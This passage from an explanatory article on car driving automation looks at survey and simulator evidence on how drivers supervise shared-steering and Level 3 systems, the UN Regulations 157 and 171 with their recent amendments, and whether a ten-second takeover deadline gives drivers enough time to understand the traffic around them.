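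Owners of the systems that share steering were 29% more likely to say they would move to one side when passing the swerving trailer, after adjustment for what they would do without automation. They were also 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel, after adjustment for how often they usually drove hands-free. Mueller and colleagues suggest that shared steering encourages drivers to stay involved even if they don't consciously recognize the design.

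That may be true, since drivers can get used to the feel of a wheel without being able to describe how the system works. But people chose their own cars, and each design came from only two brands. Ford and Nissan owners also used their systems more often. Differences between the buyers, or in other features of the cars, could explain the results. An experiment could isolate the effect of steering by giving drivers the same car with either kind.

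Nobody observed these owners driving. Their answers about hands-free use are memories of what they usually do, and their answers about the trailer are predictions, so both can differ greatly from their actual behavior. In the 2019 simulator experiment by Favarò and colleagues, cars drifted out of their lane after 69% of takeovers, but 39 of the 40 drivers called their takeover successful. Of the drivers who had first accelerated and steered, 32% remembered braking.

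### What the rules ask of the driver

Two United Nations regulations give drivers of these systems different roles. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping, and Regulation 171 covers Level 2 assistance.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that under Regulation 157, drivers may do other things while the system is active but must respond to a takeover request. The system may operate only on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When conditions go beyond what the manufacturer designed it for, it must request a takeover, carry out a minimum-risk maneuver such as stopping safely, or both. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes during a minimum-risk maneuver.

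Later changes have been narrower. An amendment adopted in June 2025 limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), part of an online register of vehicle regulations. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

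Regulation 171 leaves the driver responsible at all times. Its introduction requires drivers to constantly monitor both their surroundings and the system, according to the UN commission UNECE (2024).

In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed changes that would let Level 2 cars start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reported that drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. The Council called the technology risky. Norway worried that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party sent the draft to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote, and a Council of the EU document lists changes to both regulations on the forum's June agenda.

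These changes would replace maneuver approval with supervision. When a driver has to approve overtaking, the car at least waits for an answer before it acts. Under supervision, the driver has to notice a bad decision and stop it after the car has started to act. In the experiments, though, drivers did not always check carefully before approving a maneuver.

### Is ten seconds enough?

Australia's 2021 draft rules would require a Level 3 car to begin a minimum-risk maneuver if the driver hasn't taken over within ten seconds of a request, according to iMOVE. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 meters at 60 km/h and 361 meters at 130 km/h.

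Ten seconds is long enough for most alert drivers to resume control. iMOVE recommends five to six seconds for drivers with no other task, and cognitive tasks seem to add two seconds, so ten would probably still be enough for drivers doing one. It would not have been enough for many of the sleepy drivers in Tomzig's simulator, who took 16.4 seconds on average just to press a button, although they had been given 30.

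Drivers can take longer to understand the traffic than to take the wheel. In simulators, visually distracted drivers need about seven or eight seconds to notice hazards as well as someone who has been driving all along. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that, in a study on public roads by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers could take at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. A driver may therefore meet the ten-second deadline before watching the road as much as usual.

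The rule also sets a deadline for taking over but no minimum time. A driver who presses the button after one second gives up the other nine seconds of automated driving, when they could have checked the mirrors and found out what was wrong. Even the Dutch assessors, who know more than most people about safe driving, usually pressed the button before doing either.
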